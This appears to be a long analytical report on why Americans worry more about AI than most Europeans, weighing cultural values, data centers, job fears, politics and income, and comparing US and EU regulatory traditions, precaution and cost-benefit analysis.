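Hofstede also scored countries on individualism. Of the 11 countries, the United States scores highest, at 91, and Greece lowest, at 35. The correlation between this score and concern about AI is −0.04, but it should be clearly negative if individualism makes nations optimistic about technology.

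### How good are the scores?

Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, attacked the whole approach in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). He argued that employees of one American company, many of them in sales and engineering, can't represent a nation, and that Hofstede assumed that uniform national cultures exist instead of demonstrating it. He also pointed out that Hofstede's roughly 117,000 questionnaires were spread very unevenly, with fewer than 200 respondents in 15 countries.

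Greece was one of the 15, so the correlation of 0.21 depends entirely on a country with one of the least reliable scores. Some published lists put Greece at 100 instead of 112, which lowers the correlation to 0.17. Poland and Hungary weren't part of the original IBM analysis, and their scores came later.

In his reply, *Dimensions Do Not Exist* (2002), Hofstede said that using a single company was a strength. IBM employees in different countries had the same employer and similar jobs, so nationality was the main difference between them. They didn't have to be typical of their compatriots as long as they were untypical in the same way everywhere. He accepted that nations are imperfect units for studying culture but said they were usually the only ones available. He described his dimensions as tools for thinking and said their correlations with many other national statistics had shown that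 they were useful.

Hofstede's argument about matched employees is good and makes the ranking of countries more believable than McSweeney allowed. It helps less where the samples were small. It also depends on IBM having attracted the same kind of person everywhere, but a job at an American multinational probably meant something different in Athens than in New York. Even a score that predicts many other things about a country may not predict its attitudes toward AI.

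The scores fit the laws better than they fit the attitudes. The United States (46) and the United Kingdom (35) have no equivalent of the AI Act, while the nine EU members average 76. This is the most favorable evidence for Hofstede, but it consists of only three cases (the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU), and the first two share other things, such as a legal tradition. The same AI Act also applies to both Sweden, which has the lowest score of all, and Greece, which has a high one.

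### Why can values matter within countries but not between them?

Values help explain which Americans want AI regulated, but not why Americans and Germans feel differently about AI. Both findings can be true because a correlation among individuals can differ from the correlation between groups, or even have the opposite sign. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare birthplace and illiteracy. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), yet individual immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

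The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from group averages, as a reader of the state figures might have done. Someone would commit this fallacy by concluding from Hofstede's scores that a particular Greek who dislikes uncertainty must fear AI. Research on American values can lead readers to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a relationship among individuals explains a difference between groups.

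Suppose that within every country, people's concern about AI depends on their individualism in the same way, with a slope *b*. Each country also has its own starting level, which reflects everything else that affects its people, such as the news, the job market and who is in government. The difference between Americans and Germans is then:

difference in concern = difference in starting levels + *b* × (difference in average individualism)

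A US study can estimate *b* but not the other quantities. Suppose that each standard deviation of individualism lowers the share of mainly concerned people by 5 percentage points in both countries, and that Americans are on average half a standard deviation more individualistic than Germans. Individualism alone would then make the share 2.5 points lower among Americans than among Germans. In Pew's survey it was 21 points higher, so other influences would have to add 23.5 points.

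Measuring how much values contribute to the differences would require scales that work equally well in English and German, and Kahan doubts that his would.

Even if scales measured national culture perfectly, it could explain only a little of the variation in people's attitudes toward AI, because most disagreement is between people in the same country. National wealth, politics and news also explain part of the small variation between countries.

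Culture may matter more between societies that are further apart. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues asked Chinese people, African Americans and European Americans to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans resembled both groups in some ways. Ge and colleagues attribute these differences to different ideas of the self, as either independent of its surroundings or connected to them.

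"European Americans" here means Americans of European descent, so the study didn't measure views in Europe. If its explanation is right, Germans and Americans should want fairly similar things from AI, because Western societies mostly share the idea of an independent self. The study also found differences between African Americans and European Americans, which a single score for "American culture" would not show.

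Any explanation based on values has a more basic problem with timing. Most of the recent rise in American concern came within about a year, and values don't change that fast. Values may have influenced which Americans reacted most strongly to ChatGPT, but the rise itself must have come from something that changed just as quickly.

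## Do politics, jobs and contact with the AI industry explain them better?

News, layoffs and party politics can all change within a year, so they are more likely than values to explain the sudden rise in American concern. A good explanation should also account for differences within Europe, where Italians and Greeks worry much more than Germans and Swedes.

### Do Americans worry because the industry is next door?

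The Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy argues in Social Europe that Americans experience the AI industry more directly than Europeans do. Americans see the huge data centers and hear about layoffs that employers blame on AI. In Europe these drawbacks are still largely hypothetical, which may make the technology easier to embrace. In the Mandate survey, 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news. The share in European countries was a third to a half as large, or roughly 21 to 32%.

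Americans are coming into more contact with data centers. Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, counts over 1,500 in development, many of them in the South and Midwest. Opinion has also turned against them quickly. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports a Heatmap Pro survey in which 71% would oppose a data center near their homes. Nine months earlier, 42% would have opposed one and 43% would have supported one.

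But that swing came too late to explain why Americans became more concerned about AI. Concern jumped between Pew Research Center's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) shows support for data centers falling dramatically only after January 2026. In a Navigator Research survey, apparently conducted before support fell, most Americans had heard little or nothing about new data centers, and even fewer had heard of any planned for their own community.

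People's views of AI may also shape their views of data centers. Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers, and that Democrats are a big part of why the United States stands out. Democrats live mostly in and around cities, while most new data centers are being built in the countryside, so living near one is probably not the main reason for their opposition.

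Dislike of AI doesn't fully explain opposition to data centers either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of Americans who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the most frequent users. Yet frequent users were no more favorable toward data centers. Public First found that the top worry about data centers was their use of resources, which can bother people who like chatbots as much as people who don't.

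How unusual Americans look depends on the question. In a 15-country Public First poll, 26% of Americans supported building more data centers, compared with roughly a third of people in the United Kingdom, Germany and France, according to the trade news site TechInformed. That gap is about 7 points, while Mandate's is more than 30. People may accept data centers in general but not want one next door, though it's unclear why this would be so much more common among Americans. Europeans have reservations too. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025) reports demand for limits on data centers' effects on energy, water and the economy, though the group campaigns for such limits.

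### Does Britain fit?

Britain does not fit Dessewffy's argument neatly. The British resemble the French and Germans in their support for data centers, but in online polls they are almost as negative about AI as Americans. Canadians and Australians are about as negative as Americans, though neither Canada nor Australia is a leader in frontier AI.

The argument is weaker if contact means using AI. In the Mandate survey, 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot weekly, compared with 65% of Spaniards, who are much more positive about AI. Dessewffy plausibly takes the low Anglophone figures as a sign of skepticism, but using AI may also make people like it more. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an online experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, found that trying generative AI made people more positive about it. But usage doesn't explain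 everything. *Embracing GenAI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026) found that American households use generative AI more than Italian ones do, yet Americans and Italians were equally worried in Pew's 2025 survey.

A version of the argument based on news coverage is more promising. The global politics outlet GZERO Media suggests that Americans see more news about AI's disruptive potential because so many AI companies are American. Britons, Canadians and Australians can follow the same news without translation, which might explain why attitudes in the four countries are similar. But the Dutch and the Swedes read English very well and are fairly calm about AI. A better test would compare people in one European country who follow English-language news with those who don't, but nobody seems to have done this.

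### Is it mainly about jobs?

Fear of losing work to AI has grown in the United States, and it can spread even where there is no data center nearby. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among those under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. General concern about AI also rose most in this age group over those two years, which is consistent with worries about work causing it.

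So far these fears are mostly about the future. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Stanford University research cited by GZERO Media found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was only 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since people who lose a job may find another, but the difference is very large. Dessewffy therefore overstates the contrast between harms that Americans already feel and harms that Europeans only imagine.

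Many Europeans also saw AI as a job killer in 2021, before chatbots arrived and when AI had barely affected the labor market, according to a study of 37,079 people in 38 European countries described by ScienceBlog. In YouGov's 2025 survey of nine Western countries, the most common answer everywhere was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The transatlantic difference is clearer in workers' views of their own careers. Between 33 and 36% of workers in the four English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future career, compared with 21 to 28% in the five continental ones.

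Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report an experiment on whether such worries affect the rules people want. The survey covered 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Norway and seven EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Fieldwork began in spring 2024, long before the September 2026 warnings about AI. Respondents considered scenarios in which AI had different effects on employment and company profits, and said how strictly the law should regulate AI in the workplace.

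Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People seem to have considered whether the job losses came with a worthwhile benefit. The results don't fit resentment of corporate profits as the main motive, since that should have made people strictest when companies gained from cutting staff.

Sacchi and Buzzelli also asked about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted one, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Italians were the most worried EU public in Pew's 2025 survey but were among the least likely to want the authority, perhaps because many doubt that it would work.

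In Britain, as in South Korea, people can fear for jobs without being hostile to AI as a whole. In a survey reported by Euronews (2026), 68% of students worried about AI-related job losses, yet almost half thought AI was positive for the country, compared with 28% of the general public.

### Do job protection and welfare make Europeans calmer?

Losing a job is often worse in the United States. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, and most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Stricter dismissal laws and more generous benefits could therefore make continental Europeans less afraid of AI.

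There seems to be no direct test of whether a stronger welfare state reduces fear of AI. Such a test would have to compare fear across countries with stronger and weaker protection while holding other differences constant. The closest evidence is a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which people who tried generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, although they didn't feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. This links using AI to demand for a welfare state, but it doesn't show that having one reduces fear.

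YouGov's results count against the simplest version of the theory. Dismissal laws protect the job a person has now, but workers in the English-speaking countries did not stand out for worrying about their current jobs. Between 16 and 27% of workers in each of the nine countries were worried, and the English-speaking countries were spread across the ranking. The gap appears only for future careers, which dismissal laws do less to protect. Unemployment benefits and retraining could still help explain that gap.

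The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in the United Kingdom, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. Opinion on generative AI and job security was divided along very similar lines in all eight countries, although their labor laws and benefits differ widely. This is weak evidence about whether those laws and benefits affect attitudes, because countries can have similar internal divisions but different average levels of fear.

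### How much does party politics explain?

Most people don't study AI policy, so they may take their opinion from politicians they already support. The Mandate survey found strong hostility to AI among progressive voters in the United States and Britain but not among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. This suggests that left-wing values alone don't make people hostile to AI.

In the United States, even people's expectations about their own work differ by party. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. Democrats more often have degrees and office jobs, which may explain some of the gap. Party loyalty probably explains some of it too, since the Republican president opposes new restrictions on AI.

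However, party can't explain why Americans as a whole are more worried than most continental Europeans. Even among Republicans, 49% were mainly concerned about AI in 2026, 14 points above the median of the nine EU members in Pew's 2025 survey. Party also can't easily explain the 2023 jump in concern, when Republicans were the more worried party. It better explains which Americans have become more worried since then.

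In continental Europe, ideology seems to affect whom people trust with AI more than whether they fear it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that supporters of right-wing populist parties tend to trust the EU less than other people do and the United States more. The parties include Alternative for Germany, France's National Rally, Spain's Vox and Poland's Law and Justice, as well as Reform UK in Britain. Their supporters may simply like Donald Trump and dislike Brussels, in which case their answers are weak evidence of their views on AI.

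Sacchi and Buzzelli found that people on the left wanted stricter rules for workplace AI than people on the right, but that the effect on jobs mattered more than ideology. Radical-right voters responded to the effect on jobs as much as anyone. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. The gap between the American parties has grown further since they published in March.

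### Are people in richer and more democratic countries more skeptical?

People under authoritarian governments may be used to decisions that nobody explains to them, and so may be less troubled by a machine that can't explain its own. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from the Hungarian research institute KRTK, tested whether acceptance of AI is lower in democracies. They combined an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, run from November 2024 to January 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10.

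The table gives the estimated change in each attitude, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, for every extra point on the Democracy Index. "Population and income" covers the average age, the share of women, education and GDP per person. "AI literacy" covers people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and whether they have had training.

| Attitude | No controls | Population and income | AI literacy | Both sets |
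|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Seeing AI as trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

More democratic countries are less favorable to AI on all three measures, but the controls remove most of this relationship. With both sets of controls included, the result for trust is no longer statistically significant. Controlling for AI literacy alone reduces the relationship between democracy and acceptance by about three quarters, so much of the apparent effect of democracy may come from differences in how familiar people are with AI.

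Kiss and Rosa-García also controlled for culture, using an index of how individualistic or collectivist countries are. The results for acceptance and trustworthiness remained significant. They also held up with democracy scores from 2017, which makes it less likely that they reflect AI's effect on political systems. But the cultural index is missing for some countries, and not at random. With both sets of controls, there are 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries, so the estimates could easily reflect quirks of a few countries. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that the study can't show that democracy causes skepticism.

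Even if democracy does lower acceptance of AI, the effect is too small to matter here, and it is in the wrong direction. Sweden scores about 1.5 points higher than the United States on the Democracy Index, so the estimate with both sets of controls implies that acceptance of AI should be lower in Sweden by 1.5 × 0.046, or about 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. But in Pew's survey, Swedes were far less worried than Americans. Democracy doesn't explain the differences between EU countries well either, since Hungary scores much lower than Sweden but has almost the same share of mainly concerned people (33% and 31%).

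National income explains attitudes better across the world. According to TechSpot's summary of Pew's 2026 survey, people in poorer countries were much less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many were unsure. Income also fits the high level of worry in the United States, which is richer per person than any of the ten European countries in Pew's 2025 survey. But Greece is one of the poorest of the ten, and Greeks were almost as worried as Americans.

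### Which explanations fit both the American turn and the differences within Europe?

Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of representative Swiss samples from January and February 2022 with surveys from July and August 2023, and finds significant declines in four of seven decision-making scenarios. American concern jumped during the same period, so the two shifts probably had a partly shared cause. The arrival of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

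Income, democracy and welfare systems change slowly, as cultural values do, so they can't by themselves explain a change within a year or so. They might still affect how strongly people react to a sudden event. The fight over data centers is too recent to have started American hostility to AI but may have reinforced it.

Job fears and news coverage fit the timing best. Both could have spread quickly once people saw what chatbots could do. Job fears also fit the later change among young people. In Britain, net positive feeling about AI among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

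Within Europe, job fears could explain why Greeks are so worried about AI, but those fears are nearly as common in France, where people are much calmer about it. Job fears don't explain Italian attitudes well either. YouGov found Italians almost as upbeat as Spaniards about AI's effect on job security, although Pew found Italians much more worried about AI in general. No single explanation accounts for both the shift in American attitudes and the differences within Europe. Most plausibly, generative AI alarmed people in many countries at about the same time, and local job prospects, news and politics affected how far the alarm spread and whether it lasted. Testing this would require yearly European figures from before ChatGPT, which Pew doesn't have.

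## Do American and European governments treat new technology differently by tradition?

Europeans are less worried about AI than Americans but have the stricter law, so public attitudes can't explain the difference in regulation. The explanation may be a cultural difference between the governments. Officials learn from their predecessors how to judge a new technology, and American and European officials may have learned different lessons even where their voters agree. One version of this idea is that the two groups of officials tell different stories about what technology is for. Another is that European officials regulate as soon as they suspect harm, while American officials first compare costs with benefits.

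### How do governments picture the future?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science at Harvard, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a publicly shared picture of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling define these as "imagined forms of social life and social order" built around innovative projects. The definition covers how people should live together as well as what they should invent. A government that imagines AI doctors in every village will probably fund and forbid different things from one that imagines AI soldiers, even if both buy the same computer chips.

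Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, applied the idea to nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries associated nuclear power with nationhood. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run out of control and needed "containment". South Korea saw nuclear power as "atoms for development", an imported technology that would help build the nation. They argue that these views led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. An accident presumably does more damage to a government that has promised containment rather than growth.

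American officials described nuclear technology as a powerful invention restrained by a responsible state, which is close to how people now think of European AI policy. American officials have therefore not always been relaxed about dangerous technology, and a country's view of one technology is a poor guide to its view of the next.

Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compared biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany, added the idea of "civic epistemology", the ways a society publicly tests claims before acting on them. She found that Americans tested claims through open conflict, with rival experts attacking each other's figures in courtrooms and hearings. The British relied more on individuals with a record of public service, and Germans on committees that represented the main interests and looked for consensus. An American agency that expects a lawsuit therefore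 needs figures it can defend in court, while a German ministry needs to include the main interests in its committees. Because Britain and Germany also differed from each other, even this theory doesn't describe a single European style.

Both of Jasanoff's concepts are hard to test, because a researcher who already knows a country's policy can nearly always find a story in its official documents that fits the policy. These stories would be better evidence of a tradition if they stayed the same when the government changed and didn't also appear on the other side of the Atlantic.

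### What is the official American story about AI?

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. Its first sentence says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the introduction compares winning it to winning the space race. The plan describes the prize as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It aims for the most powerful AI systems in the world and promises to free companies from red tape. The introduction doesn't mention AGI.

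Describing AI as a race gives a stronger argument against national rules than against international ones. If the aim is to finish first, a rule that delays models by a month is a setback when it applies only to American models, but not when it applies to every country's. But the administration has shown little interest in binding international rules either, and one of the plan's goals is to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that might write them.

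The plan also addresses some dangers. It includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity. It calls for AI tools to be "trustworthy", a word EU officials often use, and for constant vigilance against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks.

One passage contradicts the idea that Americans are naturally adventurous with technology. The White House complains that large, established organizations are slow to adopt AI, especially in health care, and partly blames distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It wants the government to help create a "try-first" culture in American industry, which implies that it does not think such a culture already exists.

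In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the official term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race for Super Intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." This is mostly a change of name rather than a decision to build superintelligence. The website applies the new term to existing programs, including a 2025 order on exporting American AI. It also reuses the Action Plan's claim that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, with "SI" in place of "AI".

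American officials don't all agree on AI policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president favored working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented the executive order. But Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the president's new task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

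The American government's view of AI also changed with the president. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, from 2023, had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, so that goal is the best candidate for a lasting American view. The public only partly shares it, since fewer than half of Americans consider leading in AI very important.

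### Do European officials reject AGI, doubt it or want their own?

EU officials usually describe the AI they want as "trustworthy" and "human-centric". In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. "Human-centric" means that AI should serve people's welfare and respect their rights. Both terms appear in the first article of the AI Act, which lists promoting the use of such AI as one of the law's purposes. The EU wanted people to trust AI partly so that they would use it. The White House later made a similar point when it complained that distrust slows adoption.

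The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, proposed building up to five "gigafactories", computing centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By July 2026 the EU was inviting bids for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The plan also mentions AGI by name. The Commission anticipated that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap toward AGI "matching human capabilities", according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

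In a speech at a budget conference in May 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." She then argued, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, that nobody could predict where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, so the budget had to be able to respond fast. She was arguing for flexible spending and didn't propose either to build AGI or to prevent it.

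In a November 2025 letter, more than 70 AI scientists asked the European Commission president to retract her statement about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They called it hype from technology companies and urged her to seek impartial scientific evidence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, report that the number of signatories later passed 200, and also object to the passage on AGI in the Commission's plan. According to The National (2025), her claim was based partly on statements by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists warned that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

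Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than her critics expected. In July 2026, the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarized the views of more than 100 experts, who said that frontier AI had struggled with simple work only about three years earlier but had since become almost too capable for existing tests to measure. The complaint about her sources is a separate matter, because a forecast can be right even if it came from someone who sells chips. The dispute also fits Jasanoff's national styles poorly, since she considered publicly attacking the government's evidence typical of Americans, but here the scientists were attacking the European Commission's evidence.

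Outside experts have pressed the EU to take AGI more seriously. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues, from institutions including the RAND research institute, the Centre for Future Generations think tank and the University of Oxford, judged that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe was "underprepared". European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They warned that Europe might have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI, similar to the 2024 report on European competitiveness she had commissioned from Mario Draghi.

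### Should Europe build frontier AI or buy it?

A group convened by the German economist Monika Schnitzer tried to answer this question in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The group's senior council includes Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former vice-president of the European Commission. The group worked independently of the EU, but one author presented the strategy on November 18 to the AI Board, which brings together the member states (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

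The strategy's main aim is to guarantee Europe access to frontier AI. It concentrates on foreign suppliers because successfully developing frontier AI in Europe would be extremely expensive. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech newsletter article, reports the group's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in its first three years.

Even the cheaper option requires a lot of construction. According to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026), the strategy aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. Tripling Europe's share means more than tripling its capacity, because other countries are building too. If the world's capacity grew fourfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold.

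European governments have since decided to build a research laboratory, though on a much smaller scale. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative, a nonprofit. The Élysée, the French president's office, announced it in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will start with just over €1 billion, compared with the €800 billion estimate. Governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, or roughly a ninth of the chips in one gigafactory. The laboratory can't expect to outspend OpenAI or Google. Its founders instead want open research that goes beyond large language models and is too long-term for private investors.

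European officials don't reject AGI, and their most senior representative said publicly that something like it was close. The most vocal doubters were scientists outside the Commission. Officials want reliable access to frontier AI and some capacity of their own, and they are willing to adjust regulation to get it. In a blueprint delivered in November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

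The White House talks about dominance and Brussels about sovereignty, meaning freedom from dependence on others, but this difference may reflect their positions in the AI industry more than their traditions. A country with most of the leading companies can plausibly aim to dominate, while one that buys from them worries about being cut off. Where Europeans are ahead, they can sound much more like Americans. For example, Stanciuc reports that the strategy calls for willing member states to exploit the "chokepoints" that Europe owns in the AI supply chain, above all the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

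Britain has taken both cautious and permissive approaches to AI within a short time. In November 2023, its government hosted the first global summit on AI safety and set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In February 2025, under a different government, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

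### What would precaution and cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Governments endorsed a version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and EU treaties have made it a basis of environmental policy since the 1990s. In cost-benefit analysis, regulators instead compare a rule's expected gains and losses and favor it only if the gains are larger. Ronald Reagan made this a general requirement for major federal regulations in 1981, and later presidents kept it in modified forms.

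Suppose that a company wants to release a new frontier model, and a regulator can either allow this or order six months of testing first. The delay would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits. The model might enable a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage, and testing would prevent the attack in 80% of cases. If *p* is the probability of the attack without testing, then in billions of dollars:

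expected damage avoided = *p* × 0.8 × 500 = 400*p*

Testing is worth its cost if 400*p* is more than 10, so *p* must exceed 2.5%. The table shows what happens if experts disagree about *p*.

| Probability of an attack | Expected damage avoided ($ billion) | Cost of delay ($ billion) | Result of cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 10 | Release now |
| 1% | 4 | 10 | Release now |
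| 5% | 20 | 10 | Test first |
| 10% | 40 | 10 | Test first |

An analyst whose best estimate is 1% would allow the release. An official who follows the precautionary principle would probably order the tests, because the damage would be serious and some experts put the probability at 10%. The two rules lead to different decisions in this case, as the popular contrast between Europe and America would suggest.

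They agree again if the possible damage is large enough. If it were $5 trillion, a 1% probability would give an expected saving of $40 billion, and the analyst would order the tests too. Cost-benefit analysis can be extremely strict when the possible harm is human extinction. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone would cost $3,400 trillion. Six months of testing that prevented extinction in 80% of cases would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction exceeded about 1 in 270,000.

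Few officials would trust such a calculation, since nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. But the calculation shows that a government could use cost-benefit analysis to justify very strict rules for frontier AI. Whether a government does so depends mostly on how likely its officials think a catastrophe is.

The precautionary principle has its own difficulty, because delay can also be dangerous. Holding the model back for six months might delay a medicine it would have helped to discover, or give a less careful company time to release its own model first. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

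The official European version of the precautionary principle is milder. In 2000, the Commission advised officials to keep precautionary measures proportionate and open to revision, and to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The Rio Declaration also called for "cost-effective" measures. The Commission also estimates the costs and benefits of its major proposals, including the AI Act.

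American law contains some very precautionary rules. A 1958 law known as the Delaney Clause banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. In both America and Europe, drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. A country can take this precautionary approach to medicines while being permissive about software.

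### Did the two sides change places?

David Vogel, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American and European governments have treated new technology differently. He found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were typically stricter than European ones from about 1960 to 1990. Since then, the stricter new rules have more often been European.

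Ozone-destroying chemicals are an example from the earlier period. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, when the science was still uncertain, while the European Community settled for a partial cut. The pattern was similar for medicines. In the early 1960s, the American official Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In West Germany, where it was sold without a prescription, thousands of babies were born with malformations.

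Europe regulated more strictly in several later disputes. The European Community banned growth hormones in beef, and in the late 1990s the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. The United States allowed both. In 2006, the EU adopted a law requiring companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell, while American law largely left it to the government to show that a chemical was dangerous.

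Vogel explained the reversal by three changes:

- **Public pressure.** In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. This and other failures made Europeans demand more protection, while several American scares came to look exaggerated.
- **Politicians' preferences.** Republicans increasingly opposed new regulation, but in Europe many parties of the center-right continued to support it.
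- **Standards of evidence.** In 1980, the US Supreme Court threw out a strict limit on workplace benzene because the agency hadn't shown that the existing risk was significant. The EU moved in the opposite direction when it adopted the precautionary principle.

None of these changes required a new national temperament in America or Europe. On AI, Vogel's causes now conflict with each other in the United States. Public pressure for rules is strong and growing, but the administration prefers voluntary cooperation with companies. If Vogel is right, a change of politicians would make strict federal rules on AI much more likely, even with no change in American values.

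### Was there really a reversal?

Vogel's critics doubt that famous disputes represent regulation as a whole. People remember genetically modified food because Europe and America disagreed about it, but the many risks they treat alike get little attention. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, tried to avoid this bias.

One study compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks from earlier research, drew 100 at random, and compared how strictly the United States and Europe regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. It found no significant difference on average across all the risks and years. It did find some evidence of a modest shift toward greater European strictness from about 1990, as Vogel's account would predict, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change in which side was stricter.

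The book's case studies also include risks on which Americans were more cautious than Europeans after 1990. To prevent the spread of mad cow disease, American authorities turned away blood donors who had spent long periods in Britain, though nobody had yet shown that people could catch it from a transfusion. Another chapter concerns terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government, supported by Britain, argued for acting on uncertain evidence of a grave threat, while France and Germany wanted more proof.

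The random sample is a better way to compare regulation in general, but it could easily miss a reversal confined to famous risks. If 2% of the risks on the list were politically prominent and the two sides had swapped positions on all of them, a sample of 100 would contain about two such risks, with a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of containing none. The results would still look much like the actual ones, with a small average shift and no change for most risks.

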